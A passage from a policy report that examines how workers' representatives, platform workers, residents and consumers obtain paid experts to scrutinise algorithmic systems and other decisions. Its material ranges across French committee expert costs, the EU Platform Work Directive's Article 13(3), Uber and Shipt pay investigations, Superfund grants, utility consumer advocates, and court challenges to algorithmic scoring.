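CMS objects that suspension can punish firms that honestly believed they had no duty to consult. It accepts that an AI roll-out, unlike an office move, can still be stopped, but wants judges to weigh the harm of suspension and check that the committee's opinion can still make a difference. The judge in the France Télévisions case concluded that management's final decision could still benefit from the opinion. But none of the orders required an employer to change a tool, and employers can introduce the system as planned after the consultation. A committee that uses the delay only as a threat may win concessions without anyone examining the system.

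### How often do committees pay for experts?

The best official figure for how often committees commissioned expert reports predates the reform. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, cited a labour ministry count of about 1,300 reports a year for 26,000 health and safety committees, an average of one per committee every 20 years. That count covers every subject the committees dealt with, from dangerous machinery to reorganisations, so reports on software were probably even rarer.

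A report can be expensive. In a case that reached the Cour de cassation (2022), an expert firm first forecast 39.5 days of work for €71,100, then reduced this to 39 days for €63,180, including tax. Almost all of the saving came from lowering the daily rate from €1,800 to €1,620. This is one disputed bill rather than an average, but it shows that a full French report can take far longer than the single day the German government expected for an AI expert.

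At that price, the committee's 20% share would be €12,636. The Labour Code gives a committee in a firm of the insurer's size a yearly operating budget of 0.2% of the payroll. If the payroll were €20 million, the budget would be €40,000, and one report would use almost a third of it. If the payroll were €3 million, the budget would be €6,000, less than half the committee's share. Under the code, the employer pays the whole bill if the budget is too small and the committee has not moved surplus money to its social activities in the previous three years.

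Before the 2017 reform, employers paid the full fee for almost every kind of expert, according to CMS's *Le droit à expertise du comité social et économique*. Mraouahi (2020) explains that the reform left the grounds for appointing experts largely unchanged but extended cost-sharing to make committees more responsible for what they commissioned. Opponents in the Assemblée nationale warned that cost-sharing would widen the gap between large and small committees. They proposed exempting firms with fewer than 500 employees and committees with budgets below €50,000, which would have included the insurer's committee.

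Use of experts seems to have fallen since then. The CFDT (2022), one of the largest French union confederations, found a decline in a survey of its activists, and IRES (2024), a research institute linked to the unions, also reports that committees use expert firms less. Unions opposed much of the reform, so official counts would be more convincing. The reform also merged several bodies into one, which left fewer committees that could appoint an expert and gave their members more subjects to cover. A survey that only measures how often committees use experts can't show whether they lack the time to brief one or can't afford the fee.

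Comparing reports on new technology with reports on serious risks could separate these causes, because employers pay only 80% of the cost of the former but still pay the full cost of the latter. If committees were put off by their share of the cost, reports on new technology should have fallen more sharply. If both fell equally, lack of time or the merger would be the more likely cause.

### What an accredited expert would look for

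These disputes reached court before any expert had reported on the AI systems, so the rulings contain no expert findings about them and cannot show whether an expert's report led an employer to change a system. Crédit Mutuel introduced Watson, and the later orders only required employers to pause and consult.

*Réformer le travail par l'enquête ?* (Chappe, 2025) describes how accredited experts use ideas from the social sciences and ergonomics (the study of how work fits the people who do it) to analyse the situation that worries the committee and suggest ways to organise the work better. These methods suit many of the questions AI raises at work. For example, an expert could interview the insurer's claims handlers about whether they cut difficult calls short to protect their scores.

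Testing whether the tool marks part-timers down is a different job that requires someone who can analyse the data. CS Group's committee apparently saw the need for such technical work. As a fallback, it asked the judge to appoint a neutral expert to analyse the programs' algorithms and determine whether they used AI and whether they could evaluate or monitor staff. The judge did not consider the request, because the committee had already won its main claim. A committee that wants both kinds of inquiry therefore has to find an accredited firm that employs data specialists, or pay for a second expert itself.

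## Can platform workers get an expert of their own?

German works councils and French staff committees get their experts under national law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, applies to couriers, drivers and cleaners who find work through apps. It lets the representatives of employed platform workers choose an expert, and larger platforms have to pay. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Platforms treat most of them as self-employed, and the right to an expert does not cover the self-employed.

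### What Article 13(3) offers

The directive applies to companies that use an app or website to organise work requested by customers, and that use automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. The insurer is not such a company, so the directive does not cover its scoring tool.

A platform must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce such systems or substantially change their use. Under Article 13(3), the representatives may get help from an expert "of their choice", as far as they need one to examine the matter and form an opinion. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays the expert's costs, provided they are proportionate. The European Commission's 2021 proposal set the threshold at 500, so the final text covers more medium-sized platforms.

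On paper, Article 13(3) is more generous than the German or French right. German works councils must agree on the expert with the employer, and French committees normally pay 20% of the bill when the subject is new technology. Both rules look hard to reconcile with Article 13(3) where a platform has more than 250 workers.

But the threshold may exclude some very large platforms. *The Platform Work Directive* (Wray, 2026), a guide written for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), takes it to mean 250 employees. On that reading, a delivery app with 40 office staff and 5,000 self-employed couriers would not have to pay for an expert. The directive makes it easier for couriers to prove they are really employees, and a successful claim could bring the platform over the threshold.

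Subcontracting makes the count even harder. If 40 small firms each employ 150 couriers, and all 6,000 take their orders from one app, no single firm reaches 250. The directive requires that people hired through intermediaries have the same level of protection as those hired directly, which is a good argument for counting all 6,000, but Article 13(3) does not specify how to count them. This is a practical problem in Germany, where *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour in food delivery.

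The directive also does not define "proportionate". The 39-day French report that cost €63,180 would cost about €13 per worker at a platform with 5,000 workers, but about €250 per worker at one with 251. A smaller platform could reasonably call that price disproportionate even if the work were the same.

### What the expert would have to work with

The directive gives representatives several documents that a German or French expert might have to fight for:

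| Material | What it contains | When representatives get it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection impact assessment (Article 8) | The platform's assessment of how its data processing puts workers' rights at risk | After the platform has asked for their views and completed it |
| Description of the systems (Article 9) | The data used, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing pay | Before use, before changes that affect working conditions, and on request |
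| Evaluation (Article 10) | The effect of individual automated decisions on people, including on working conditions and equal treatment | At least every two years |
| Figures on work and pay (Article 17) | Numbers of people by level of activity, and average hours and income for those who work regularly | Every six months, with the averages only on request |

The impact assessment goes beyond general EU data protection law. Wray explains that under the general law, a company can decide whom to consult and does not have to share the result with workers.

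The description of the systems is probably the most useful of the four for an expert, but how useful depends largely on how "main parameter" is defined. Wray recommends a definition from the Spanish union CCOO that covers the variables an algorithm uses, the weight of each one, and the rules and instructions that guide them. A platform that read the term more narrowly might list only distance, time and demand, in order of importance.

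Even a description that gives exact weights can fail to reveal a pay cut. Suppose a platform pays couriers €1 per kilometre and 20 cents per minute, then lowers the rates to 90 cents and 18 cents. Every courier earns a tenth less for the same trip, but the relative importance of distance and time stays the same, so the description need not change. The average income figures might reveal the cut, but they wouldn't show whether it affected all couriers equally or mostly those who work evenings.

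The two-yearly evaluation could answer that question because it must look at equal treatment. If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination, it has to take the necessary steps, which may include changing or abandoning the system. A European Commission report cited by Wray suggests that platforms examine a representative sample of decisions, since nobody could check them all. The platform carries out the evaluation and involves workers' representatives. An expert could help them a great deal, for example by checking how the platform drew its sample.

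None of these documents lets the expert rerun the system or analyse the platform's full records. Workers can obtain some of these records themselves, because Article 9(6) entitles them to the personal data their work generates, including ratings, and they can tell the platform to send it directly to someone else, such as the expert. Courts can also order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential, but only once a case has begun. Wray expects platforms to invoke trade secrets outside court, as companies already do when people ask for their data under general data protection law.

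### Where the right stops

Article 13(3) provides for an expert only when representatives are informed and consulted about new systems or substantial changes. Representatives have no right to a paid expert for the two-yearly evaluation, for reading the impact assessment, or for helping a courier who asks the platform to reconsider a suspension. The lack of expert help with suspensions could matter a lot. In a survey of platform workers in Texas cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing.

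Gradual changes are another weak point. A platform that cut its rates by 2% every month would pay about 22% less after a year, yet could claim that no single cut was substantial.

Member states may also limit how often representatives can request an expert, as long as the help remains effective. A limit of one expert a year might suit a firm that replaces its scheduling software every five years, but it would work badly at a delivery platform that changed its pay rules each season. States can also let unions and employers agree on arrangements that differ from those in Article 13, provided these respect the overall protection of workers.

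Workers without representatives get written information about planned changes but no consultation, and therefore no expert. Representatives of the self-employed are slightly better off. Under Article 15 they can receive the impact assessment, the description of the systems and the results of the evaluation, and can request a review of individual decisions, but only to protect personal data. Article 13 does not apply to them, so a union acting for self-employed drivers could obtain much of the same paperwork as one acting for employees but would have to pay for its own expert to read it.

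The duty to pay for an expert is also more weakly enforced. A platform that breaches the rules on data and automated decisions can be fined as much as under general data protection law, but each state sets its own penalty for refusing to pay an expert, which must be "effective, dissuasive and proportionate".

The ETUC guide recommends that governments attach the right to an expert to every right the directive gives workers over algorithms, and that they extend those rights to all workers, inside and outside the platform economy. It cites an OECD employer survey in which 79% of European firms used some form of algorithmic management, meaning automated systems that assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. If a country followed this advice and kept the threshold of 250, the insurer would have to pay for its works council's expert. Governments can do this because the directive sets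 only a minimum.

### Most countries missed the deadline

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published work plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania. Lithuania's parliament has passed the necessary changes to the Labour Code, but they take effect in January, according to the headline of 15min's *Nuo sausio*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had said France would be late.

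The press has paid little attention to experts. Neither Haász nor Simet and Bacciarelli mention them when summarising the directive, and both concentrate on employment status and automated decisions. Coverage of the individual laws has a similar emphasis. Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026) reports that Estonia's law makes platforms explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest them. Italy's decree has applied since 2 December to platforms that use automated systems to organise employed or self-employed work, according to Zazoom's *La direttiva europea sulle piattaforme digitali e un colpo al potere dell’algoritmo* (2026). It is unclear whether any of the four countries capped the number of experts or gave one to the self-employed. In Italy the answer may depend partly on unions and employers, since the headline of Il Sole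 24 Ore's *Piattaforme digitali regolate dalla contrattazione collettiva* describes platforms as governed by collective bargaining.

In the other 23 countries, representatives generally cannot enforce the right against a private company yet, because a directive binds governments and national law does not yet contain it. A works council at a German delivery firm, for example, would still have to rely on section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will weaken existing labour laws. The directive bars governments from using it as a reason to reduce platform workers' existing protection or their representatives' existing powers.

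### What Uber drivers found by pooling their data

Nobody has yet had time to use the new right, but workers and technologists have investigated platforms without it. In Britain, Uber drivers used data protection law to request copies of the data the company held about them. One driver's records show little more than which weeks were good or bad. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, worked with University of Oxford researchers to combine the records of 258 drivers, covering 1.5 million trips.

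For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns, Jake Stein and colleagues worked with drivers and union organisers to decide what to examine, then compared trips before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. Under dynamic pricing, an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Average hourly pay before drivers' costs, adjusted for inflation, fell from about £22 to about £19, while Uber's usual share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%. On some trips, Uber kept more than half the fare. Drivers also waited longer for jobs, and their pay became less predictable and more unequal.

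Uber said it did not recognise the figures and that it guaranteed drivers at least the minimum wage. This doesn't directly answer the finding, because a driver's pay can fall by £3 an hour and still exceed the minimum wage. A better objection is that a comparison over time cannot isolate the effect of the algorithm. If more drivers joined Uber in the same period, each would have waited longer even under the old prices. But that would not explain why Uber's share of the fare rose.

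Uber paid nothing for the work and only had to answer the requests. The university and the non-profit paid for it, and drivers gave their data and time. The study's main consequence so far seems to be legal. In November 2025, Worker Info Exchange demanded that Uber stop using the pay system and threatened a collective claim in the Netherlands.

### Screenshots from Shipt

Shipt, an American grocery delivery company owned by Target, used to pay its workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it switched to a formula it did not disclose. Willy Solis, a Shipt worker in Texas, began collecting screenshots of colleagues' pay. Dana Calacci, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a tool that read screenshots workers sent by text message and compared their pay with what the old formula would have given them. Calacci describes the project in *Shipt's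 Algorithm Squeezed Gig Workers. They Fought Back* (2024), an article in IEEE Spectrum.

About 200 workers took part, and about 40% of them had lost at least a tenth of their pay. Shipt had presented the new formula as a better match between pay and effort. Both can be true, because a formula can raise pay for difficult orders and still leave many workers worse off. The workers publicised the results and protested, but did not get the old formula back. As with Uber, the company paid nothing towards the investigation.

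The 40% figure may also exaggerate the damage, since workers whose pay has just fallen have more reason to send in screenshots. Suppose only 20% of all Shipt workers had lost a tenth of their pay, but were three times as likely as the others to take part. They would make up 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%, of the sample. The project still proved that some workers had taken substantial pay cuts, which Shipt's own description of the formula did not reveal.

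### Would a paid expert have found more?

Neither group would have qualified for the European right to an expert. Britain has left the EU, and Shipt's workers are in the United States. Shipt also treats its workers as independent contractors, whose representatives would get no expert under Article 13 even in the EU.

If the right had applied, the biggest gain would probably have been time. Both companies' changes were clearly substantial, so an expert could have asked questions before any worker lost money. The obvious request would have been for each company to apply its new formula to the previous month's orders and count how many workers would earn at least 10% less. A company could do this in an afternoon using its full records, so the result wouldn't depend on which workers chose to send screenshots. The directive does not oblige a platform to run such a test, but refusing during a consultation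 would be awkward.

A test on past trips would have missed some of what the Uber drivers found. Longer waits depend on how many drivers log on and how passengers react to new prices, which can be seen only after the change. An expert would need to return some months later, when Article 13(3) may no longer apply and the year's quota of experts may be used up.

The volunteers could publish everything, which a paid expert might not be able to do. Consultation under the directive follows the arrangements in the older EU rules on informing employees, which impose confidentiality on experts. An expert who learned the weights in a pay formula from the platform might be able to tell only the representatives. The workers had no right to be consulted, so publicity was their main way to put pressure on Uber and Shipt.

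The two methods work better together. Employed couriers could tell their platform to send their records to an expert of their choice, and the platform would also have to pay for the analysis if it was part of a consultation. The directive also requires platforms to provide a private channel for workers and their representatives to contact each other, which would make it easier to recruit a few hundred couriers, including some with no complaint. Money would help most with the slow work of cleaning and comparing the records, which Solis had to fit around delivering groceries and Calacci around writing a thesis.

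A regulator can fine a platform, which neither volunteers nor a paid expert can do. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers, as Simet and Bacciarelli report. An expert paid under Article 13(3) can only advise the representatives, and the platform can go ahead after hearing their opinion.

Once enough countries have adopted the directive, researchers could measure what paying for experts adds by comparing platforms just above the 250-worker threshold with those just below it. Representatives at both may choose an expert, but only the larger platforms have to pay. If the larger platforms revised their systems more often after consultation, the money would be a likely reason. There may be too few platforms near the threshold for a firm answer, and some might keep their headcount below 250 to avoid paying. The Commission must review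 the directive by December 2029.

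## What happened when residents and consumers were given money for experts?

Nobody has yet measured what a paid expert does for platform workers, but the United States and Canada have funded experts for residents and electricity customers since the 1970s. These experts had to persuade a public body, such as an environmental agency or a utility regulator, whereas a company that introduces an AI system usually makes the decision itself.

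| Scheme | Who pays? | Who chooses the expert? | What can the expert influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund technical assistance grants | The environmental agency, with a contribution from the residents' group | The residents' group | The agency's clean-up plans, before they are final |
| State consumer advocates | The state | The advocate, usually a political appointee | Electricity prices, through evidence to the regulator and appeals to court |
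| California's intervenor compensation | The utility, after the case | The group that takes part | Decisions of the state's utility regulator |
| Ontario's intervenor funding, 1989 to 1996 | The organisation proposing the project | The group that takes part | Decisions of the energy and environmental boards |

### An adviser for people living near polluted sites

Superfund is the American programme for cleaning up the country's most dangerous hazardous waste sites. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it and selects the clean-up method for each site. Since 1988, EPA has given residents' groups grants to hire their own technical advisers.

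eCFR's *Grants for Technical Assistance* (2000) bars town councils, universities, groups affiliated with a national organisation and groups that take money from a possible polluter from receiving a grant. Only one group per site can hold a grant at a time. The first grant is at most $50,000, and the group must contribute 20% of the project's cost, though it can count its board members' unpaid hours towards this. In 1992 an average clean-up cost about $25 million, so the maximum first grant was 0.2% of that.

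The adviser can study EPA's reports, visit the site, explain the risks at public meetings and help the group comment on EPA's plans. The group cannot spend the grant on lawsuits, challenges to EPA's final decisions or new measurements, including split sampling, in which a second laboratory analyses part of the same sample. Under similar rules, an expert for the insurer's council could point out that the vendor had tested its tool only on daytime calls, but could not test it on evening calls.

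In a variant of the scheme closer to the insurer's case, the suspected polluters pay for the community's independent adviser under a technical assistance plan, which EPA negotiates as part of a settlement.

### Most communities never applied

*EPA's Superfund TAG Program* (Hembra, 1992), a report to Congress from its audit office, found that EPA had awarded only 103 grants, although about 1,150 communities were potentially eligible. The grants used 29% of the money Congress had authorised. Only 114 communities had applied, so refusals explain little of the shortfall.

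The application package was 31 pages long, and getting a grant took about nine months on average. Hiring an adviser took another six months. One group of residents met for 12 weeks to fill in the forms, guided by a student volunteer.

EPA's regional offices also differed greatly in how much they promoted the grants. The most active region had seven people working on the programme and a video advertising it, and 35% of its eligible communities had a grant. The least active region had nobody working only on the programme, and 2% of its eligible communities had a grant. If every region had matched the most active one, EPA would have awarded about 400 grants. At the usual size, these would have cost more than Congress had authorised. An EPA official pointed out that regions also have different needs, so promotion may not explain the whole gap.

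Take-up was still low two decades later. EPA's *Formative Evaluation of the OSWER Community Engagement Initiative* (2013) counted 350 grants and 1,652 priority sites, so at most about one site in five had ever had a grant. Superfund staff in six of the ten regions knew of communities that still needed technical help, but only two of the Superfund officials interviewed named a lack of resources as an obstacle. The main problem was probably that too few residents had the time and skill to apply for a federal grant and manage it.

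The programme has at least survived, and EPA still invites applications in *Applying for a Technical Assistance Grant (TAG)*. Newer programmes have been less secure. Laws passed under President Biden created much larger community grants and a network of technical assistance centres, but grants were cut within a few years. EDGI, a research group, added up the damage in *The Cost of Cuts to EPAs Environmental Justice Grants* (2025).

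### Did the clean-ups improve?

Nine of the ten grant holders that Hembra's team of auditors asked were satisfied with their advisers. But the team did not choose the ten at random, and their satisfaction doesn't show whether the advisers changed anything.

In *Citizen groups and scientific decisionmaking*, Daley (2007) compared the clean-up methods EPA chose at sites across the country with and without active citizen groups. Some of these groups held technical assistance grants, and others were community advisory groups, which give residents a regular forum for discussing the site. EPA was more likely to choose a method that protected health where such groups had formed, even after Daley allowed for differences between the sites.

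Communities do not organise at random, which makes it hard to isolate the adviser's effect. A town with a retired chemist and a sympathetic member of Congress might get both a grant and a better clean-up, even if its adviser made no difference. Daley therefore used a treatment effects regression, which estimates what leads a community to form a group and uses that estimate to correct the comparison of clean-ups. The correction depends on the quality of the estimate, and the data are unlikely to record factors such as the presence of a retired chemist. An active group also holds meetings and talks to the press, so the adviser may deserve only part of the credit for a better clean-up.

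By contrast, a dissertation by Petrie (2004) found that greater community participation went with longer clean-ups and less desirable methods. This could easily be because a slow or disappointing clean-up gives residents both time and reason to organise. The grant rules reinforce the pattern, since an expected clean-up of more than eight years is one of the grounds on which a group can ask for more than $50,000. Daley's result is somewhat more convincing because Daley tried to correct for who organises, but the evidence that advisers improve clean-ups is still thin.

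Residents of St Lawrence Island, Alaska, had both an independent adviser and a formal role in the clean-up of contaminated sites left by the American military. In 2001 they and a campaign group got the Army Corps of Engineers to set up an advisory board for the clean-up, and a series of federal grants paid for an independent scientist to attend its meetings. The residents chose Ronald Scrudato, a geologist they knew from an earlier research project, and kept him each time the grant came up for renewal. *Community-based participatory research projects and policy engagement to protect environmental health*, an account by people involved, credits the board with getting the Corps to give the communities information about its investigations that they had not received before. The residents might have got this information without Scrudato, but they would have had more trouble using it.

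### Advocates for electricity customers

American states regulate what electricity companies may charge. In a rate review, the utility presents its costs to a public utility commission, other parties dispute them, and the commissioners decide. They usually also set the allowed return on equity, which is the yearly profit prices should provide, as a percentage of what shareholders have invested.

Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created a consumer advocate, a public office that argues for customers in these reviews. Energy prices were rising steeply at the time, and many people feared that utilities had captured the commissions. The advocate resembles the third player that Ayres and Braithwaite propose in *Tripartism*. The advocate receives everything the utility files, can hire expert witnesses and can appeal to the courts. Customers do not choose the advocate; in most of these states,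 the governor or the attorney general makes the appointment. In 2009 an average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million.

Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, analysed all 1,349 major electricity rate reviews between 1980 and 2007. They estimate that a consumer advocate lowered the allowed return by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 13.5%. The average utility in 2007 had $1.75 billion of shareholders' equity, so the reduction comes to $7.9 million a year. Spread over all customers, that would take $6.12 off a household's yearly bill.

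A saving of $6.12 is too small to justify a household hiring an economist, but the total saving from one average utility is several times the yearly budget of a typical advocate's office. Fremeth and colleagues also found that utilities in states with an advocate were 14 percentage points less likely to go through a rate review in a given year. They suggest that utilities expecting a challenge kept their costs down or put off asking for more money.

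In a 2006 Illinois case, Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11.0%. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, hired an expert witness who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower figure. The commission set the return at 10.045% and commented on the value of the group's approach. But the commission's staff had already recommended 10.19%. Unless the expert had also influenced the staff, the group's evidence can explain at most 0.145 of the 0.955 percentage points cut from the company's request.

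### How far to trust the estimate

Fremeth and colleagues compare each state with itself over time, so lasting differences between states, such as Texas and Vermont, cannot produce the result. The estimate therefore depends on the 17 or so states that created an advocate during the period, most of them in the early 1980s. Allowed returns began a long nationwide fall a few years later. The analysis adjusts for interest rates, which probably drove much of the fall, but if something else also lowered returns everywhere, the estimated effect of the advocates may include some of that decline.

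To deal with another possible bias, the researchers used the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints against government, as a stand-in for whatever leads a state to create a consumer advocate. The estimated effect then rose to 0.83 points. The argument for using ombudsmen is that they do not take part in rate reviews. But a state inclined to have an ombudsman may also have commissioners who favour consumers, which would make the larger figure too high, so the smaller estimate seems safer.

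A lower return shows that the decision changed in customers' favour, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, and a return that is too low can discourage a utility from maintaining its network. Households also gained because advocates shifted charges from homes to businesses. This saved an average household about $42 a year, far more than the lower return did, but the estimate is the least reliable in the study because it relies on only three states that created an advocate after 1990. A similar shift could happen with AI. If the insurer's council used its expert to win better scores for full-timers at the part-timers' expense, the employees as a whole would be no better off.

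### California pays the groups afterwards

California has a public advocate too, but it also compensates private groups that take part in its utility commission's cases. Under state law, a group must have made a substantial contribution to the decision, and the utility pays the award and can recover it from its customers. The commission awarded $25.5 million from 2008 to 2012, or about $5 million a year, according to the California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (July 2013).

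The California State Auditor (2013) found administrative weaknesses but concluded that the commission had generally followed the law. One weakness was that nobody formally checked intervenors' qualifications. The San Diego Reader reported that the head of a local consumer group had not been an active member of the state bar, which the commission discovered only in 2011.

Payment was also slow. The law gives the commission 75 days to decide a claim, but it often took longer. A follow-up, the California State Auditor's *Report 2012-118 All Recommendation Responses*, lists 34 overdue claims. Six were on hold because of appeals or a rehearing, and the commission gave no justification for the other 28. The commission said it had added staff and begun to track claims in detail.

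These delays matter because the group has to pay its expert long before it knows whether it will get the money back. A new tenants' association probably cannot survive the wait, though an organisation that brings cases every year can. According to *State Auditor vindicates CPUC Intervenor Compensation Program*, by the Consumer Federation of California, an interested party, the audit concentrated on the ten groups that had received the most money over five years. The audit could therefore show whether these regular claimants had earned their awards, but not who had stayed away. Regular claimants do have advantages, since they know the regulator's methods and can notice when a utility contradicts what it said in an earlier case.

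### The Berger inquiry

In the 1970s, companies wanted to build a pipeline to carry gas from the Arctic through Canada's Mackenzie Valley. The Canadian government appointed Judge Thomas Berger to examine the consequences. Berger visited every community on the route over 21 months, according to KAIROS Canada's *Justice Thomas Berger Speaks Out on Northern Gateway Review Process*. The inquiry also arranged public money for Indigenous and environmental organisations. ABlawg (2016), a Canadian law blog, lists intervenor funding and community hearings on traditional knowledge among the milestones of the northern pipeline reviews.

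Residents could describe where they hunted and fished, and what a construction camp might do to a village, without a consultant's help. The funding allowed organisations to employ people to work through the companies' technical studies and question their experts at the formal hearings. Otherwise, the inquiry would have had to rely on its own staff to find weaknesses in the companies' case.

Berger recommended a permanent ban on pipelines across the northern Yukon coast and a ten-year delay on any pipeline in the Mackenzie Valley. According to Abele, the inquiry read its mandate broadly and looked at how social, economic, cultural and political development were connected. With that scope, it might have reached similar conclusions from the community hearings alone, so it is hard to say how much difference the funded experts made.

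Funding was much less generous in the next major review of a Mackenzie pipeline. Gary Park reports in *Interveners unhappy with Mackenzie funding* that 36 groups asked for money and 19 of them shared C$380,000, a tenth of the total requested and an average of C$20,000 each. The Canadian Arctic Resources Committee and two partners asked for almost C$80,000 and received C$15,000, which the committee's spokeswoman said was inadequate for reviewing thousands of pages of technical information. At the French expert's rate of €1,620 a day, the average grant would pay for roughly eight days of work.

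### Ontario made the developer pay

Ontario made intervenor funding a legal duty in 1989. The Government of Ontario's *Intervenor Funding Project Act* (1990) allowed a panel to order the organisation behind a project to fund groups taking part in hearings before the province's energy and environmental boards. The groups chose their own lawyers and consultants. This arrangement is close to making the insurer pay for its council's expert, except that a panel decided who received money and a board decided what happened to the project.

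Valiante and Bogart (1994), two law professors who evaluated the act for the province, quote a residents' group that described such groups as "staffed by concerned volunteers working out of their kitchens". The group claimed that no government agency watches a neighbourhood as closely. Such volunteers know a lot about the place but need someone else to check a hydrologist's calculations, much as the insurer's councillors know the evening shift but not the model.

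The evaluation found broad support for the act's aims, and the province extended the three-year trial to spring 1996, according to a speech in the federal parliament published by openparliament.ca (1995). The act then expired under its own terms. In *environmental rights now*, the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, blames Mike Harris's cost-cutting government and notes that no later government has revived the act. Consumer advocate offices in the United States have lasted much longer, and Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished one. These offices are permanent, so closing one takes a political decision, whereas Ontario's government only had to let the act expire.

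*Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector*, an article in Energy Regulation Quarterly, explains that Ontario's energy board still runs a smaller scheme, which pays intervenors' costs, including expert witnesses, out of charges on the utilities. But large industrial and commercial customers dominate the consumer side, according to an Ivey Business School policy brief with the same title (2016). These customers have large bills and trade associations, so they would probably have sent experts anyway. Funding whoever turns up can therefore leave households as poorly represented as before.

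The speech that praised Ontario's act was part of a debate on a similar law for all of Canada. The federal government had funded participants in some environmental reviews since 1991, but nothing guaranteed the money, as a supporter of the law pointed out in openparliament.ca's record of the debate. An opponent replied that a guarantee would become unmanageable, invite lawsuits from rejected groups and create groups that existed only because of the funding. The Superfund figures are evidence against the fear of too many applications, at least where grants are small and the forms are long. It is partly true that funding creates groups, but this is also a benefit, because residents who would otherwise have stayed at home now have a group. The main risk is that the group represents nobody except its organisers.

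### When no public body has to decide

The strongest numbers in this record come from utility regulation, where experts have unusual advantages because a commission cannot ignore an advocate's evidence. The commission must have a reasonable basis for its decision in what the parties have presented, and it must explain why it prefers one position to another. A court can overturn a decision that lacks such an explanation.

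At the insurer, the closest equivalent to a commissioner is the chair of the conciliation committee, who has a role only when the council's consent is required. When the council only has to be consulted, no outside body judges the insurer's reasons. An effect like the one Fremeth and colleagues found is therefore more plausible where workers have a right of consent.

Some American advocates are moving away from formal cases. In a survey by Katz and Schneider (2023), advocates described working groups, task forces, legislative hearings and press conferences as essential to their work. Such meetings often lack a formal record or a duty to give reasons, so they resemble talks about an AI system at work more closely than formal cases do. The data of Fremeth and colleagues cover rate reviews, so they do not show how much influence advocates have in these meetings.

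The public record is just as important. A Superfund adviser can be useful without taking samples because EPA has already studied the site, often at a cost of millions of dollars, and must let residents see and comment on its plans. Similarly, a utility has to file evidence for the price it wants. For many AI systems, nobody has done a comparable study, or the vendor keeps it private. A ban on new measurements like Superfund's would do far more damage there, because advisers would have few documents to interpret.

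The timescales also differ. Taking fifteen months to obtain a grant and hire an adviser is bearable when a clean-up lasts ten years, but the insurer wants an answer within weeks. Utilities in the study went through a review every 3.6 years on average, so they had reason to prepare for the advocate's questions. An employer that buys one scoring tool and doesn't expect to face the same expert again has less reason to test the tool in advance.

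Public agencies that use AI are an intermediate case. Someone who loses a benefit because of an algorithm can often appeal, and may be able to bring an expert to court. Rejected job applicants are worse off. Like electricity customers, they are scattered and each has too little at stake to pay for an expert, so a standing advocate would suit them better than a grant they must organise to obtain. But the advocate would need a body to hear its evidence, and most hiring tools are never reviewed by a commission that could reject them.

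## What happens when people judged by an algorithm bring an expert to court?

People judged by an algorithm often have to sue before they can see how it works, whereas advisers to residents and electricity customers could start from evidence that an agency or a utility had to publish. Teachers in Houston, disabled adults in Idaho and a murder defendant in New Jersey all went to court with an expert, and each expert got a different degree of access to the algorithm.

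| Case | What could the expert see? | What did the expert find? | Who paid? | What was the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, teachers' scores | The vendor's code, on a laptop in a lawyer's office | Several faults, but no way to reproduce the scores | The teachers' side, though the district later paid $237,000 in legal fees | The district may not dismiss teachers over scores they cannot check |
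| Idaho, care budgets | The formula and the data behind it | Bad data and an unreliable formula | The residents' lawyers, over $40,000 | A judge struck down the formula, but the state still had no new one in January 2026 |
| New Jersey, DNA software | Nothing before the appeal | Reasons why the code needed checking | The defence, run by the state's public defender | An appeal court ordered access to the code |

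### Houston teachers challenge their scores

From 2011, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher improved pupils' test results compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret. The district made low scores a ground for ending a contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014.

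The economist Jesse Rothstein and the education researcher Audrey Amrein-Beardsley examined the system for them. Amrein-Beardsley summarises their findings in the National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS*. After months of negotiation, SAS let Rothstein view its code in its lawyer's San Francisco office, but Rothstein still could not reproduce the scores. Rothstein also ran a different model on the district's data and got quite different rankings. Teachers with few pupils nearly always landed in the middle category. Teachers whose pupils were still learning English were less likely to score well, but Rothstein could not tell whether the model was biased against these teachers or they were less effective.

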